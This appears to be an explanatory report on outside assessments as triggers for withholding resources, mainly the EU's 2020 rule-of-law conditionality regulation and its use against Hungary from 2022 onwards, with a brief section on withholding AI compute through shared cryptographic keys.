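# EU rule-of-law conditionality and democracy scorecards as outside triggers for withholding money or AI compute

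## What an outside trigger is and why anyone would want one

Governments and international bodies often provide money, or something else of value, only while the recipient meets stated conditions. This is usually called conditionality. Some conditions concern how a country is run, such as whether its judges are independent or its elected leaders still hold office. Under a 2020 regulation, the European Union can withhold funds from a member state whose breaches of the rule of law threaten the proper spending of EU money. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US agency that makes large grants to poorer countries, chooses its partners partly by using a scorecard that covers political rights, corruption and other factors. A separate US law stops much US aid to a government after a military coup.

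In all of these arrangements, someone has to judge whether the government still meets the condition. An outside trigger is an assessment, made by a body other than the recipient, that starts the withholding. The body that judges is the assessor, the body that holds back the resource is the withholder, and the government being judged is the target. One body is often both assessor and withholder. In principle, a published democracy score could also trigger the withholding of access to the large computing facilities used to train and run AI systems.

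### Taking power by lawful-looking steps

Most countries have their own institutions for declaring that a government has overstepped, such as a constitutional court, a parliament or an election commission. A government that wants to stay in power indefinitely can take these institutions over by passing laws. *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), by the constitutional law scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, is the standard account. She uses the term for elected leaders using their mandate, together with formally valid legal and constitutional change, to dismantle the checks on their own power. Javier Corrales had earlier used the phrase for Hugo Chávez's rule in Venezuela, meaning a mixture of passing new laws, twisting old ones and declining to enforce inconvenient ones. Scheppele emphasizes the deliberate making of new law.

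Her main example is Hungary. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party won 68 percent of the seats in parliament with 53 percent of the vote. A single two-thirds vote of parliament could amend the constitution, so the party could legally change any law, including the constitution itself. Among other changes, it lowered the retirement age for judges, which was formally a personnel policy. But Hungarian judges rose to leadership posts through long careers, so the oldest judges tended to run the courts, and retiring them early opened nearly half of the lower-court presidencies to new appointees.

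Steps like this are hard to object to because each tends to have a respectable precedent. Democracies set many different retirement ages for judges. Orbán's enlargement of the Constitutional Court looked like court packing, but he also let individuals bring complaints to it, and a court with many new cases plausibly does need more judges. Critics could not tell which it was. When the Polish government later moved against its own judiciary, it claimed to have borrowed all of its reforms from another EU member state, which it did not name. Scheppele argues that constitutional democracies legitimately differ in their rules, and that the new autocrats look for ordinary rules that become toxic when combined. If she is right, an assessor who judges each law separately will find every one of them normal.

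A funder might want an outside judgement because a government can capture its own courts. It took Orbán three years to capture the Constitutional Court. After that, his party had chosen most of the judges who would rule on the legality of his government's actions. A funder who had promised to pay as long as Hungary's courts found the government's conduct lawful would have kept paying. Scheppele thinks appeals to the constitution come too late at this stage, because the constitution has become a hollow shell.

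An outside assessor is useful only if it examines how power works in practice and has the local knowledge to do so. Scheppele's warning is largely about outsiders, who may conclude that a country is in decent health if they merely note that elections still take place and nobody is breaking the law. She describes governments that rig elections through technical rules in ways that election monitors miss.

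Timing is also a problem. On her account, the pretence of constitutional government disappears entirely a bit more than a decade after the first reforms. Some countries turn back well before that. Ecuador's president Rafael Correa, who had rewritten the constitution to strengthen his office, eventually accepted that he could not extend his term and let an election go ahead. So a trigger that fires at the first worrying law will catch some governments that would have pulled back anyway, and one that waits for proof will fire when there is little left to protect. It is also unclear how widely the pattern holds. *Autocratic Legalism 2.0*, by de Sa e Silva, introduces the work of a group of scholars who set out to test its main assumptions on Brazil, India and South Africa.

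Another reason to want an outside trigger, besides captured courts, is that those who could withhold money or compute are often reluctant to do so. A donor may need the target's military bases or its vote in some council, and a test run by someone else makes it more embarrassing for the donor to ignore a violation. A published test also lets a government know in advance what it would lose by taking a given step, which may deter it. The historical cases are mixed on whether either effect occurs in practice.

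However, an outside assessor can be wrong, and it is not accountable to anyone in the country it judges. That country can fairly ask why foreign experts should decide what its citizens receive. This objection seems much stronger when the country has a legal claim to the resource, as an EU member has to its share of the common budget, than when the resource is a gift.

### Four parts and two questions

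The arrangements differ, but each has an assessor, a measure, a decision rule and a resource. The measure is what the assessor reports, such as a score or a finding that a coup took place. The decision rule specifies what happens to the resource given that report.

A scholarship works the same way. Suppose a university stops paying a student's fees if her average mark is below 60 at the end of the year. The examiners are the assessor, the average is the measure, the year-end cutoff of 60 is the decision rule, and the fees are the resource. Each part can go wrong separately. The examiners may be lenient or afraid of her. She may pick easy courses, which raises her average without her learning more. The rule may be badly written, and the fees may be too small for her to care about.

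The measure and the decision rule should be kept separate because the same measure can be used in very different rules. For example, if a hypothetical country's democracy score falls from 0.80 to 0.65 in a year, on a scale from 0 to 1, a rule that withholds below 0.50 would not apply, but a rule that withholds after any one-year fall of more than 0.10 would. The second rule would not apply to a country that has scored 0.20 for thirty years. A proposal to withhold based on a democracy score therefore also needs to specify the rule.

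Two more questions apply to every case. One is who can override the result, either by giving the resource to a target that fails the test or by refusing it to one that passes. Most people would want the scholarship committee to be able to keep paying a student who was ill in the spring, but the same power lets it keep paying a generous donor's son.

The other question is how the target gets the resource back. The fees could resume as soon as the average recovers, after a full good year, or on a signed promise to work harder. This is harder with governments, because undoing a law does not undo its effects. If Hungary had simply raised the judges' retirement age again, the people who had since become court presidents would have kept their posts. A withholder has to decide whether to require the old law or the old state of affairs, and the target will naturally offer whichever is easier.

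### What the trigger sets off

Outside triggers also differ in how much follows from the assessment alone. Some are automatic, meaning that withholding follows with no further decision by anyone. A prepayment electricity meter, for example, cuts the supply when the credit runs out.

Other triggers start a procedure. In some schools, the head teacher must call in the parents after a certain number of absences, but what comes of the meeting depends on the people there. The EU's 2020 regulation works similarly. A finding by the European Commission leads to a proposal, which the member states' governments then vote on.

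Some outside assessments only inform people. Diners can read a restaurant's hygiene rating in the window and decide whether to eat there. Newspapers, investors and diplomats use published democracy scores in much the same way, and no one has to act on them.

An automatic trigger is attractive because it gives the target no opportunity to lobby the withholder. Lobbying moves instead to whoever produces the measure and whoever can rewrite the rule. Mistakes also take effect at once, whereas a procedure gives the target a chance to point them out, or to stall. An automatic trigger can still depend on human judgement. Unlike an electricity meter reading, a democracy score rests on people's opinions about courts and newspapers, so the assessors may have plenty of discretion even when the withholder has none.

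A trigger that looks automatic can in practice work like one that starts a procedure. For example, a law may order the withholder to stop paying after a coup but require an official to declare first that the events amounted to one. An override that officials use every year has the same effect.

### The assessors

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, scores countries every year using expert ratings. More than 4,200 experts have contributed. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that covers 202 countries and territories and goes back to 1789. V-Dem's two main scores run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index covers elections and the freedoms that make them meaningful, and the Liberal Democracy Index adds checks on the executive and equality before the law. V-Dem's definition of electoral democracy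 requires that elected officials actually hold power, which is the sort of condition that, on Scheppele's account, needs to be checked.

Freedom House is an American non-profit that has rated countries since the 1970s. A country earns 0 to 4 points on each of 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, for a maximum of 100, and these points determine whether it is labelled Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Outside analysts assessed 195 countries and 13 territories for Freedom House's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026), and the published ratings are a consensus among the analysts, expert advisers and Freedom House staff.

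The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators combine 35 existing sources on how people perceive the quality of governance into six indicators for 214 economies: voice and accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, rule of law and control of corruption (Kaufmann and Kraay 2024). Using many sources should reduce the effect of one unusual source, but it cannot correct a mistake that the sources share.

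The European Commission, the EU's executive body, manages the EU budget and publishes a yearly report on the rule of law in each member state. It is separate from the governments it judges but hardly independent of their politics, since each of them nominates one commissioner.

Whether a trigger fires can depend on who does the assessment. Nord and colleagues report that in 2025 the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Freedom House lowered the country's score for the same year by three points, to 81 out of 100, but still rated it Free. A rule triggered by a change of category would therefore have fired under the first assessment but not the second.

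### AI compute and its keyholders

Most existing arrangements withhold money. The argument for withholding computing power too is that advanced AI might make lawful-looking takeovers easier. Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* that exclusive access to such systems could help a small group with political strategy and propaganda, and with finding legal weak points in constitutional safeguards, work that Orbán's lawyers had to do without AI.

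AI compute means the specialised chips, and the data centres that house them, on which developers train and run large AI systems. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is unusually easy to withhold because chips are physical objects and a few companies dominate several steps in making the advanced ones, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share. They also discuss splitting the "start switch" for very large computing jobs among several keyholders. Each would hold a cryptographic key, and the chips would begin work only once every keyholder had approved the job. Sastry and colleagues compare this to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorised person to open them. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an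 NPT for AI*, describes the same arrangement for training the most advanced models. A keyholder who refused to sign whenever a government failed some test of democracy would be acting as a withholder. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no prototype of such a scheme and rated it "speculative", the lowest of four feasibility ratings. Nobody has settled who would choose the keyholders, or what should happen when one of them does not respond. Sastry and colleagues add the political worry that a scheme that stops any one party from acting alone also gives enormous power to every party with a veto.

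## The EU conditionality regulation and the suspension of Hungary's funds in 2022

National governments choose the projects and sign the contracts for most of the EU's budget, and the EU relies on each country's own auditors, prosecutors and courts to catch fraud. If a government has taken over those bodies, nobody inside the country is likely to stop the money from going to its friends. The EU passed its conditionality regulation in 2020 to deal with this, and first used it in 2022, against Hungary.

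The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which together pass most EU laws, adopted *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2092 on a general regime of conditionality* (2020) on 16 December 2020, and it has applied since 1 January 2021. Voters elect the Parliament's members, while ministers from the member states' governments vote in the Council.

The European Commission's first draft, from 2018, was much closer to an automatic trigger. A Commission proposal to withhold money would have taken effect unless a large majority of governments voted it down within a month. Under the final law, a proposal takes effect only if a large majority votes for it.

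### What the Commission has to show

Under Article 2 of the regulation, the rule of law includes transparent, accountable, democratic and pluralistic lawmaking, and law certain enough for people to know where they stand. It also includes a ban on arbitrary action by the executive, protection of people's rights by independent courts, separation of powers, and equality before the law. Article 3 lists three signs that a government may be in breach: endangering the independence of judges, failing to prevent or punish unlawful decisions by public authorities, and limiting legal remedies, for instance by not carrying out court judgments.

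Much of what Viktor Orbán's government did after 2010 would fit somewhere on those lists, but under Article 4 the EU can withhold money only if a breach also affects the sound management of its budget or its financial interests, or seriously risks doing so, "in a sufficiently direct way". The article names several areas where this can happen, including the authorities that award EU-funded contracts, the auditors, the prosecutors who pursue fraud, the courts that review all of these, and cooperation with OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. It also covers other conduct that matters to the budget.

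Taking a critical radio station off the air may be a serious attack on democracy, but it has no obvious link to the EU budget, so the Commission cannot use the regulation against it. The link is direct if a government lets a minister dismiss the judges who hear disputes over EU-funded building contracts. A packed constitutional court falls somewhere in between, since it may rarely hear a case about EU money but stands above the courts that do. The Commission has to decide how indirect the link can be. It does not have to prove that EU money went missing, because a serious risk is enough.

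Article 5 lists the protective measures the EU can then take. Where the Commission pays a government body directly, the EU can suspend payments, end an agreement, refuse to enter new ones or call in a loan early. Where national authorities manage the money and the Commission reimburses them, the options include holding up the approval of a whole spending programme, suspending payments, and suspending or cutting commitments. A commitment is the EU's legal promise to set money aside for a programme, and the payments follow over several years.

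The measures must be proportionate to the breach's actual or potential impact on the EU budget. They must also take into account the breach's nature, duration, gravity and scope, and fall as far as possible on the spending it affects. A government that has wrecked its courts could therefore face a small suspension if little EU money runs through the damaged part, while a much less oppressive government with corrupt road contracts could face a large one. This makes more sense if the aim is to protect the money than if it is to punish bad government.

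The legislators also tried to protect the people the money is meant for. If the EU suspends a programme under which a small firm has a signed grant for new machines, the firm's government still owes it the money on the usual deadlines. The government must also report to the Commission every three months on whether it is meeting such obligations. If the firm is not paid, it can complain to the Commission through a website, but only with proof that it has lodged a formal complaint with its own authorities. That is a lot to ask of a firm whose next contract may depend on those authorities. The protection covers only existing entitlements, so it does not help anyone hoping for a new grant.

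### From the first letter to the vote

Article 6 contains the procedure.

1. If the Commission has reasonable grounds to think the conditions hold, it sends the government a written notification with its facts and reasons. It skips this step if it thinks that another EU procedure would protect the budget better.
2. The government has between one and three months to respond, and can offer remedies.
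3. The Commission assesses the response. It has a month for this, but the limit is only indicative.
4. If the Commission still wants to act, it gives the government another month to comment, in particular on whether the planned measures are proportionate.
5. Within a month of receiving those comments, the Commission sends a proposal to the Council.
6. The Council has one month to decide, or up to three in exceptional circumstances.

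The steps take about five to nine months in total. No deadline applies before the first step, so the Commission can monitor a government for years without opening a case.

A proposal can fail in the Council even though Article 6 says the Council "shall adopt" the decision. Adopting or amending the proposal takes a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. One friendly government therefore cannot block the decision, but a handful that includes some large countries can.

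A government that thinks the Commission has treated it unfairly can also ask for a discussion in the European Council, the separate body where presidents and prime ministers meet. Under the recital that provides for this, the Council should take no decision until that discussion has happened, and the process should normally take no more than three months.

The government can send evidence of new remedies at any time, and the Commission must reassess the case within a year even if the government sends nothing. Only the Commission can propose lifting the measures, and the Council then votes again. The EU cannot put suspended commitments back into the budget more than two years after the year to which they belong, so a government that delays long enough starts to lose the money permanently.

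### No score decides

The regulation calls for a "thorough qualitative assessment" by the Commission, based on sources including judgments of the Court of Justice, reports by the EU's Court of Auditors, OLAF and the European Public Prosecutor's Office, and the Commission's own annual rule-of-law report. The Commission should also consider the work of GRECO, which monitors corruption, and the Venice Commission, which advises on constitutional law. Both are bodies of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation outside the EU.

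The regulation's list of sources is open-ended because it includes "recognised institutions" generally. It does not name V-Dem or Freedom House, but the Commission could presumably cite them. The Commission must take relevant information into account, and then makes the assessment itself and decides how much weight to give each source. Freedom House has rated Hungary Partly Free since 2019, and that rating alone had no consequence under the regulation.

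Because the Commission doesn't rely on a single rating, a government is protected from one careless assessment, and the EU is protected from a government that has learned to score well on a particular index. But nobody can predict from published scores when the Commission will act, and a government facing a case can always ask why it was chosen and its neighbour was not.

### The December 2020 deal

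Hungary and Poland could not block the regulation, which needed only a qualified majority in the Council, so in November 2020 they blocked the EU's seven-year budget and Covid-19 recovery fund, which needed every government's agreement. The European Council ended the deadlock at a summit on 10 and 11 December. The leaders left the regulation's text unchanged but adopted conclusions on how the Commission would apply it. The Commission would first write guidelines, and it would propose no measures until they were finished. If any government challenged the regulation at the Court of Justice, the Commission would wait for the judgment before finishing the guidelines.

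Hungary and Poland filed challenges in March 2021, and the judgments came eleven months later. In effect, EU leaders had let the two governments hold up enforcement before anyone had examined the evidence, and the governments could prolong the delay by going to court. The European Parliament objected that summit conclusions cannot suspend a law, and in October 2021 it sued the Commission for failing to act.

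Waiting for the Court's ruling had some merit. If the Court had struck the law down after the EU had withheld billions, the EU would have had to restore the money and would probably not have tried again for a long time. But the law had been in force for over a year before the Commission could propose using it, and the delay had nothing to do with conditions in Hungary or Poland.

### The Court's answer

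According to The Budapest Times, Hungary and Poland both argued that the regulation lacked a proper legal basis, exceeded the EU's powers, circumvented Article 7 of the EU treaty, and was too vague to satisfy the principle of legal certainty. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-157/21), Poland also alleged unequal treatment of member states and a misuse of powers. Hungary brought its own case (C-156/21), and each government intervened in support of the other. The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed both challenges entirely on 16 February 2022.

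Hungary and Poland's most serious argument was probably that the regulation could achieve much the same result as Article 7 without unanimity. Article 7 is the treaty procedure for a member state that seriously and persistently breaches the EU's values, and it can end in the loss of voting rights. But every other government has to agree that the breach exists, and Hungary and Poland had promised to protect each other.

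D&T's *EU Court of Justice Rules Against Hungarian Government* (2022) reports that the Court found the regulation protects the budget from effects that follow directly enough from breaches of the rule of law, and does not penalise the breaches themselves. The Court used the same reasoning to reject the first two arguments. The EU has the power to make rules about its own budget, and a condition on receiving money from it is such a rule.

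The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the vagueness argument, holding that the principles in Article 2 already had a settled meaning in its own case law and in the constitutional traditions that member states share. *Hungary v. European Parliament and Council of the European Union*, a case summary by Law and Pluralism at the University of Milano-Bicocca, reports the finding that a government cannot treat the EU's values as an entry requirement and drop them after joining. The Court also pointed to the safeguards in the procedure, which requires the Commission to consult the target several times and allows the EU's judges to review whether it has complied.

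*EU top court paves way to cut billions to Poland and Hungary* (Baczynska, 2022) noted that the ruling could not be appealed. The EU had won, but the court upheld the regulation because it is a budget law, so the EU must show a risk to its budget each time it uses it. A version that cut funds whenever a country's V-Dem score fell below some level would probably have failed, because the score does not measure whether EU money is at risk.

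### The case against Hungary

*Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2506* (Council of the European Union, 2022) begins its chronology before the rulings, with the Commission's request to Hungary for information on 24 November 2021. The Commission finished its guidelines in March 2022. Orbán won another two-thirds majority in Hungary's election on 3 April, and the Commission formally notified Hungary on 27 April.

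The notification was mainly about public procurement, or purchasing by public bodies. The Commission alleged systematic irregularities in tenders, weak competition and poor control of conflicts of interest. It also objected that prosecutors could drop corruption cases without any effective remedy in court, and it raised concerns about public interest trusts. The Hungarian state had given large public assets to these private-law foundations, many of which were active in education and research. Their board members were exempt from conflict-of-interest rules, and members of parliament and state secretaries could sit on the boards.

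Most of the evidence is in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* of 18 September 2022. The Commission's auditors had found irregularities in both the 2007 to 2013 and 2014 to 2020 budget periods. In the second period, the EU recovered more money from Hungary through financial corrections than from any other member state. Hungary replied that procurement explained only part of these corrections and that the weaknesses were not systemic.

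The Commission also paid for a statistical study by the Corruption Research Center Budapest, which covered more than 270,000 Hungarian public contracts from 2005 to 2021. Firms with political connections were 1.5 to 2.1 times as likely to win as other firms from 2005 to 2010, and 3.3 to 4.4 times as likely in EU-funded tenders after 2011. The large increase after the change of government is harder to explain by the quality of the connected firms than a gap in a single period would be.

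Each side also cited the indices that suited it. The Commission used Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries by how corrupt experts and business people perceive them to be. Hungary ranked second to last in the EU in the 2021 edition. Hungary responded with a 2018 analysis in which the Commission's own research centre urged caution with the index, and with a 2020 EU opinion survey in which it did better than eight other member states. The Commission replied that Transparency International had since changed its method and that the index was only a "complementary indicator". It also cited a July 2022 survey in which 91 percent of Hungarians called corruption widespread, against an EU average of 68 percent. There was no rule for deciding which index should take precedence, but this mattered less because the Commission's case relied mainly on audits and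 contract data.

Hungary also argued that existing EU procedures were enough. The Commission replied that when OLAF investigated a suspicious project, the authorities could withdraw it from EU funding and pay for it with national money. The EU got its money back, but the contractor was still likely to be paid. No one necessarily faced consequences, so the same officials could do this again with the next project.

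### The single-bidder figure

One of the Commission's indicators was the share of tenders that attracted only one bid. A single bid may mean that the market has only one capable firm, but it can also mean that officials wrote the terms to fit the winner, or that other firms have stopped bidding because they expect to lose. Earlier in 2022, EU governments had noted that Hungary's share of contracts with a single bidder remained among the highest in the EU.

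Hungary pointed to the lower share for EU-funded tenders than for nationally funded ones as evidence that its controls on EU money worked. The European Commission disagreed. The share for nationally funded tenders was high, so a lower share for EU-funded ones did not prove that the controls were good, and the Commission had audits suggesting they were not.

In February 2021 the Hungarian government set a target, without a date, of reducing the share of public tenders with only one bid to less than 15 percent. In August 2022 it formally promised the EU that the share would fall below 15 percent by 31 December 2022 for EU-funded tenders and, in three steps, by the end of 2024 for nationally funded ones. If either share later rose above 15 percent in any calendar year, the government would come up with additional measures within four months. Hungary would calculate the figures by the method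 of the Single Market Scoreboard, the Commission's published comparison of how member states perform in the single market. A Hungarian state body that audits EU funds would check the calculation.

In the notification, the single-bid rate was one of several signs that outsiders used to judge whether competition was real. In the remedies, it became a target that the government itself reported and had a strong financial reason to meet. Honest competition would lower the rate, but so would a friendly firm that submitted a second bid in order to lose. The promise to lower it was still useful because it gave the Commission something concrete to check, and Hungary made sixteen other promises alongside it.

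The Commission required Hungary to have the measurement method audited in the autumn. The auditors found the method adequate, with one exception, and on 15 December the Council accepted that Hungary had completed this step. The target itself was not due until 31 December, so this first test came before anyone could know the result.

### Seventeen promises

Hungary's first reply, in June 2022, contested the findings. On 19 July it offered remedies, one day before the Commission told it that a 70 percent suspension was coming. The Commission treated the offer as too late for that stage. Hungary's second reply, on 22 August, contained the seventeen remedies that the two sides then negotiated. Hungary had to complete steps on thirteen of them by 19 November. The Commission reviewed those steps on 30 November and again on 9 December, and the Council largely followed its findings.

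| Council's verdict in December 2022 | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Autumn steps taken | Anti-corruption task force; stronger audit of EU funds; single-bid target for EU-funded tenders; single-bid reporting tool; public database of contracts; performance framework for procurement; use of the Commission's Arachne risk-scoring tool; cooperation with OLAF |
| Weaknesses remaining | Integrity Authority; anti-corruption strategies and asset declarations; public interest trusts; court review of prosecutors' decisions; transparency of public spending |
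| No step due yet | Single-bid target for national tenders; competition action plan; training for small firms; payments to small firms for the cost of bidding |

Hungary had passed eight of thirteen tests, but the Council of the European Union did not base its decision on that count. It assessed the remedies as a package, treating only the trusts separately, and the failures were in the most important parts.

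The Integrity Authority was a new watchdog that could suspend a suspicious tender for up to two months, ask other agencies to investigate, and go to court. The Commission had welcomed the plan in September, but the law did not clearly preserve the authority's powers over projects that the government later withdrew from EU funding, a loophole OLAF had already encountered. It also did not let the authority verify ministers' asset declarations, and the Commission found weaknesses in the procedure for dismissing the authority's members.

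The remedy for prosecutors' decisions to drop corruption cases had similar gaps. People could now ask an investigating judge to order prosecutors to continue a case, and could eventually try to bring it to trial themselves. But the law did not clearly specify what would happen if a prosecutor ignored the judge, nor did it make clear that the procedure covered crimes committed before 1 January 2023.

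Amendments in July 2022, during the procedure, ended the duty of Hungarian members of parliament to declare their assets. In September the government promised to extend the declarations to cover assets from 1 November. Part of the remedy therefore restored a duty that the government had removed in July, whatever its reason for doing so.

Hungary extended procurement and conflict-of-interest rules to the trusts, as it had promised, but from 1 November 2022 it again allowed senior political executives to take other paid posts, including seats on the trusts' boards. The Council concluded that this made the conflict of interest worse. As with the laws that Scheppele describes, the exception for outside employment looks harmful only when read together with the rules on who controls the trusts.

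### From 70 percent to 55

The Commission aimed the suspension at three regional development programmes for 2021 to 2027, covering environment and energy, transport, and local development. It chose them because it expected procurement to account for 85 to 90 percent of their spending.

The Commission set the percentage by judgement rather than by formula. It started from 85 to 90 percent, then settled on 70 percent after allowing for some tenders being clean and noting that programmes outside the suspension also faced some risk. It took off just five more points for Hungary's seventeen promises, bringing the estimate to 65 percent, because they existed only on paper and lacked detail.

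Hungary argued for 7 percent. It reached that figure by taking 10 percent of the 70 percent, because the Commission had applied a flat correction of 10 percent after a 2017 audit. It also cited the Court's judgment that measures must be "strictly proportionate" to the impact on the budget. The Commission replied that the old rates did not apply, because corrections repair past spending while the regulation is meant to prevent future losses.

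On 13 October, at Hungary's request, the Council used the exceptional two-month extension to see whether the reforms materialised. On 15 December it suspended 55 percent of the commitments in the three programmes. It justified a share lower than the Commission's 65 percent by the number and significance of the remedies Hungary had carried out. IEU Monitoring (2022) puts the impact at about 6.3 billion euros, which implies that the three programmes were worth about 11.5 billion together. The Commission's 65 percent would have been about 7.5 billion, and Hungary's 7 percent about 0.8 billion.

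The reduction from 65 to 55 percent between September and December was therefore worth more than a billion euros. Hungary had passed several laws in that time. It had also been blocking an EU loan of 18 billion euros to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies, and it dropped both vetoes in the same days that governments settled on 55 percent. The Council's decision does not mention the vetoes. Dropping them probably won Hungary some of the reduction, but the decision includes no calculation that would show how much.

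The Council also banned the EU from entering new commitments with any public interest trust, or any body that such a trust maintains, under programmes that the Commission runs directly or through partners. Many Hungarian universities belonged to these trusts, so they could not sign new EU grants for research and student exchanges. The protection for final beneficiaries did not help them because they had no existing entitlement to those grants. The ban therefore affected researchers and students who had not chosen the board members whose conflicts of interest prompted it.

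Suspending commitments was the mildest measure the Council thought would work. Hungary could start the programmes and would lose nothing if it fixed the problems within two years.

### Twelve years late

The Council acted one day short of two years after the legislators adopted the regulation. The first sixteen months passed before the notification, when there was no time limit and the December 2020 deal held up action. The formal procedure then took seven and a half months, and every step finished within its time limit or close to it. Counting from the Commission's first draft, which European Sources Online (2020) dates to 2 May 2018, the process took four years and seven months.

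Orbán's party won its two-thirds majority in April 2010, more than twelve years before the 2022 decision, and had captured the Constitutional Court by 2013. V-Dem had been lowering Hungary's scores for years. On Scheppele's timetable, the EU's first measures came at about the stage when a government no longer even pretends to be constitutional.

Part of the delay arose because the regulation was not available until 2021. The Commission had already spent years auditing Hungary and recovering money, and it gave the failure of those efforts as its main reason for using the new law. The EU might have acted sooner if it had passed the regulation in 2010, but procurement data would not have shown much in the first years. The gap between connected and unconnected firms in the Commission's study built up over the following decade, while the government changed the courts and the constitution almost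 at once. A test that depends on harm to the budget will tend to be late, because a government usually takes over the controls before it misuses the money.

### Too narrow, or too political

Critics who wanted stronger action, many of them in the European Parliament, thought the tool missed the main problem. Wahl (2022) reported in *Commission Proposes Budgetary Protection Measures against Hungary* that Parliament remained sceptical after the September proposal. In November, Parliament urged governments not to accept Hungary's remedies as sufficient. Its members were concerned about the courts, the media and elections as well as tenders.

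The Commission's file gives this criticism some support. In its notification, the Commission asked Hungary about judicial independence, but its final list of breaches left out endangering that independence, the first sign of a breach in Article 3. The case rested on the second sign, the failure to prevent unlawful decisions and conflicts of interest. Judicial independence was therefore a side issue in the first use of the regulation, although Hungary did promise that its courts would meet EU standards of independence, because the Integrity Authority and the new procedure for prosecutors both depended on independent courts.

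The Commission had good reasons to keep its case narrow, but they do not explain why it left the judges out altogether. The Court had upheld the regulation because of its link to the budget, so a broader case would have been easier to attack. The EU could also address the courts through the Charter condition, under which it pays some funds only if the state respects the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including its requirement of independent courts. But Article 4 of the regulation explicitly covers court review of the authorities that spend EU money, and most disputes over EU-funded contracts end up before ordinary national judges.

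The Hungarian government complained that the whole process was political. Its justice minister, Judit Varga, called the Court's rulings "politically motivated", and the ruling party, Fidesz, claimed that the EU was stigmatising Hungary over its child protection law, according to The Budapest Times. That law restricted what minors could see about homosexuality. The Commission's case two months later did not rely on the law.

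Hungary had a better argument about equal treatment. It pointed out that other member states scored worse on some of the indicators and asked why the European Commission had not opened cases against them. The Commission conceded that other countries might do worse on a single measure, but said it had judged the whole picture from many sources. That is a fair description of how the regulation works, and the contract data and audit record do set Hungary apart. But because the Commission makes an overall judgment, a government has no published standard for checking whether it was singled out.

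The Commission also sent Poland a request for information in November 2021 but took that inquiry no further under the regulation, even though the Polish government's conflict with its judges was at least as well known as Hungary's. The required link to the EU budget may explain the difference, because the Commission had no comparable record of rigged tenders in Poland. Poland had also become the main route for Western aid to Ukraine by the spring of 2022, and the Commission, which answers to the member states' governments, was almost certainly aware of this.

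## How EU money was released: Hungary in 2023, Poland in 2024, Hungary in 2026

The December 2022 protective measures against Hungary covered about 6.3 billion euros. The European Commission was withholding several times that amount under two other rules and could release the largest share without a vote by the member states.

### The other two rules

The Charter condition is part of the Common Provisions Regulation, which governs cohesion money, EU funding meant mainly for poorer regions. In 2022 the Commission approved ten Hungarian programmes under this regulation but suspended the payments because it had found problems with judicial independence, academic freedom, the child protection law and the right to asylum. The Charter condition did not require the Commission to show any risk to the EU budget, and the Commission could decide by itself when Hungary had done enough.

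The other rule governs the Recovery and Resilience Facility, a fund that the EU set up after the pandemic and financed by borrowing. Each government agrees a plan of reforms and investments with the EU and receives money as it completes the plan's milestones. Hungary had to complete 27 "super-milestones", many of them about corruption and the courts, before it could receive anything beyond an advance.

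| Rule | Held back in early December 2023 | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionality regulation | 6.3 billion euros | Council freed 4.2 billion; 2.1 billion lost for good |
| Charter condition | Nearly 22 billion, including the 6.3 billion above | Commission released 10.2 billion in 2023; about 2.2 billion still held over academic freedom, and further sums over other issues |
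| Recovery fund milestones | About 10.4 billion | Hungary has asked for 10 billion; Commission accepts 126 of 127 milestones; final decision pending |

The first two rows overlap because the three programmes that the Council partly suspended were also subject to the Charter condition. Hungary had to satisfy both rules to get that money, so meeting only one of them released much less than the headline sum.

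### December 2023

The Commission had asked Hungary for four court reforms meant to strengthen judges' independence, stop public authorities from challenging judgments, and put safeguards on the choice of the most senior judges. According to Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary*, the Hungarian parliament passed the reforms in May 2023, and the government asked the Commission to assess them in July. The Commission had 90 days, but the count paused whenever it asked a question, so the assessment lasted until December.

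By then Hungary and the Commission had agreed that only a couple of legal changes were missing, including one to prevent interference in how the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, allocates cases. The government published the final law on 13 December 2023 and notified the Commission by letter early that afternoon. Shortly after 17:30, the Commission announced that Hungary now met the Charter condition on judicial independence, which made about 10.2 billion euros available.

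EU leaders were due to meet the next day and wanted to open membership talks with Ukraine and agree a 50 billion euro aid package for it. Both needed Viktor Orbán's consent. On the Tuesday, his government had demanded all of Hungary's recovery money and the rest of its cohesion money in exchange. At the summit, Orbán let the membership talks go ahead but blocked the aid package. He gave way on 1 February 2024.

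The timing looks suspicious but does not prove a trade. The Commission had been working on the file since July and was almost out of time, and Orbán got only about a third of what he asked for. Even without a promise, the Hungarian government had a reason to finish its last law just before the summit, when the release would be most useful to everyone. But the Commission could easily have paused the deadline again by asking another question, and it chose not to.

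Casert reported in *EU parliament opens a court case over the decision to release funds* that members of the European Parliament from several groups thought the release was a bargaining chip. Parliament sued the Commission on 25 March 2024 (case C-225/24), alleging that the Commission had broken the rules, made obvious errors, failed to give reasons and misused its powers. The European Conservative, a right-wing magazine, drew a different lesson from the lawsuit in *Luxembourg Court Weighs Battle Over Hungarian Funds*, arguing that the whole policy of withholding money over the rule of law is hypocritical.

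### The Commission's defence and the Advocate General's answer

At a court hearing in October 2025, the Commission argued that it had set technical steps on judicial independence in advance, that Hungary had formally completed them, and that it was then obliged to release the money, according to Adevărul's *Ungaria riscă să returneze 10 miliarde de euro către UE*. On this view, the summit was irrelevant. The Commission has also consistently maintained that it assessed the reforms thoroughly. It could fairly point out that it released only the part tied to the courts, and that about 21 billion euros stayed blocked on the day of the release because of other problems.

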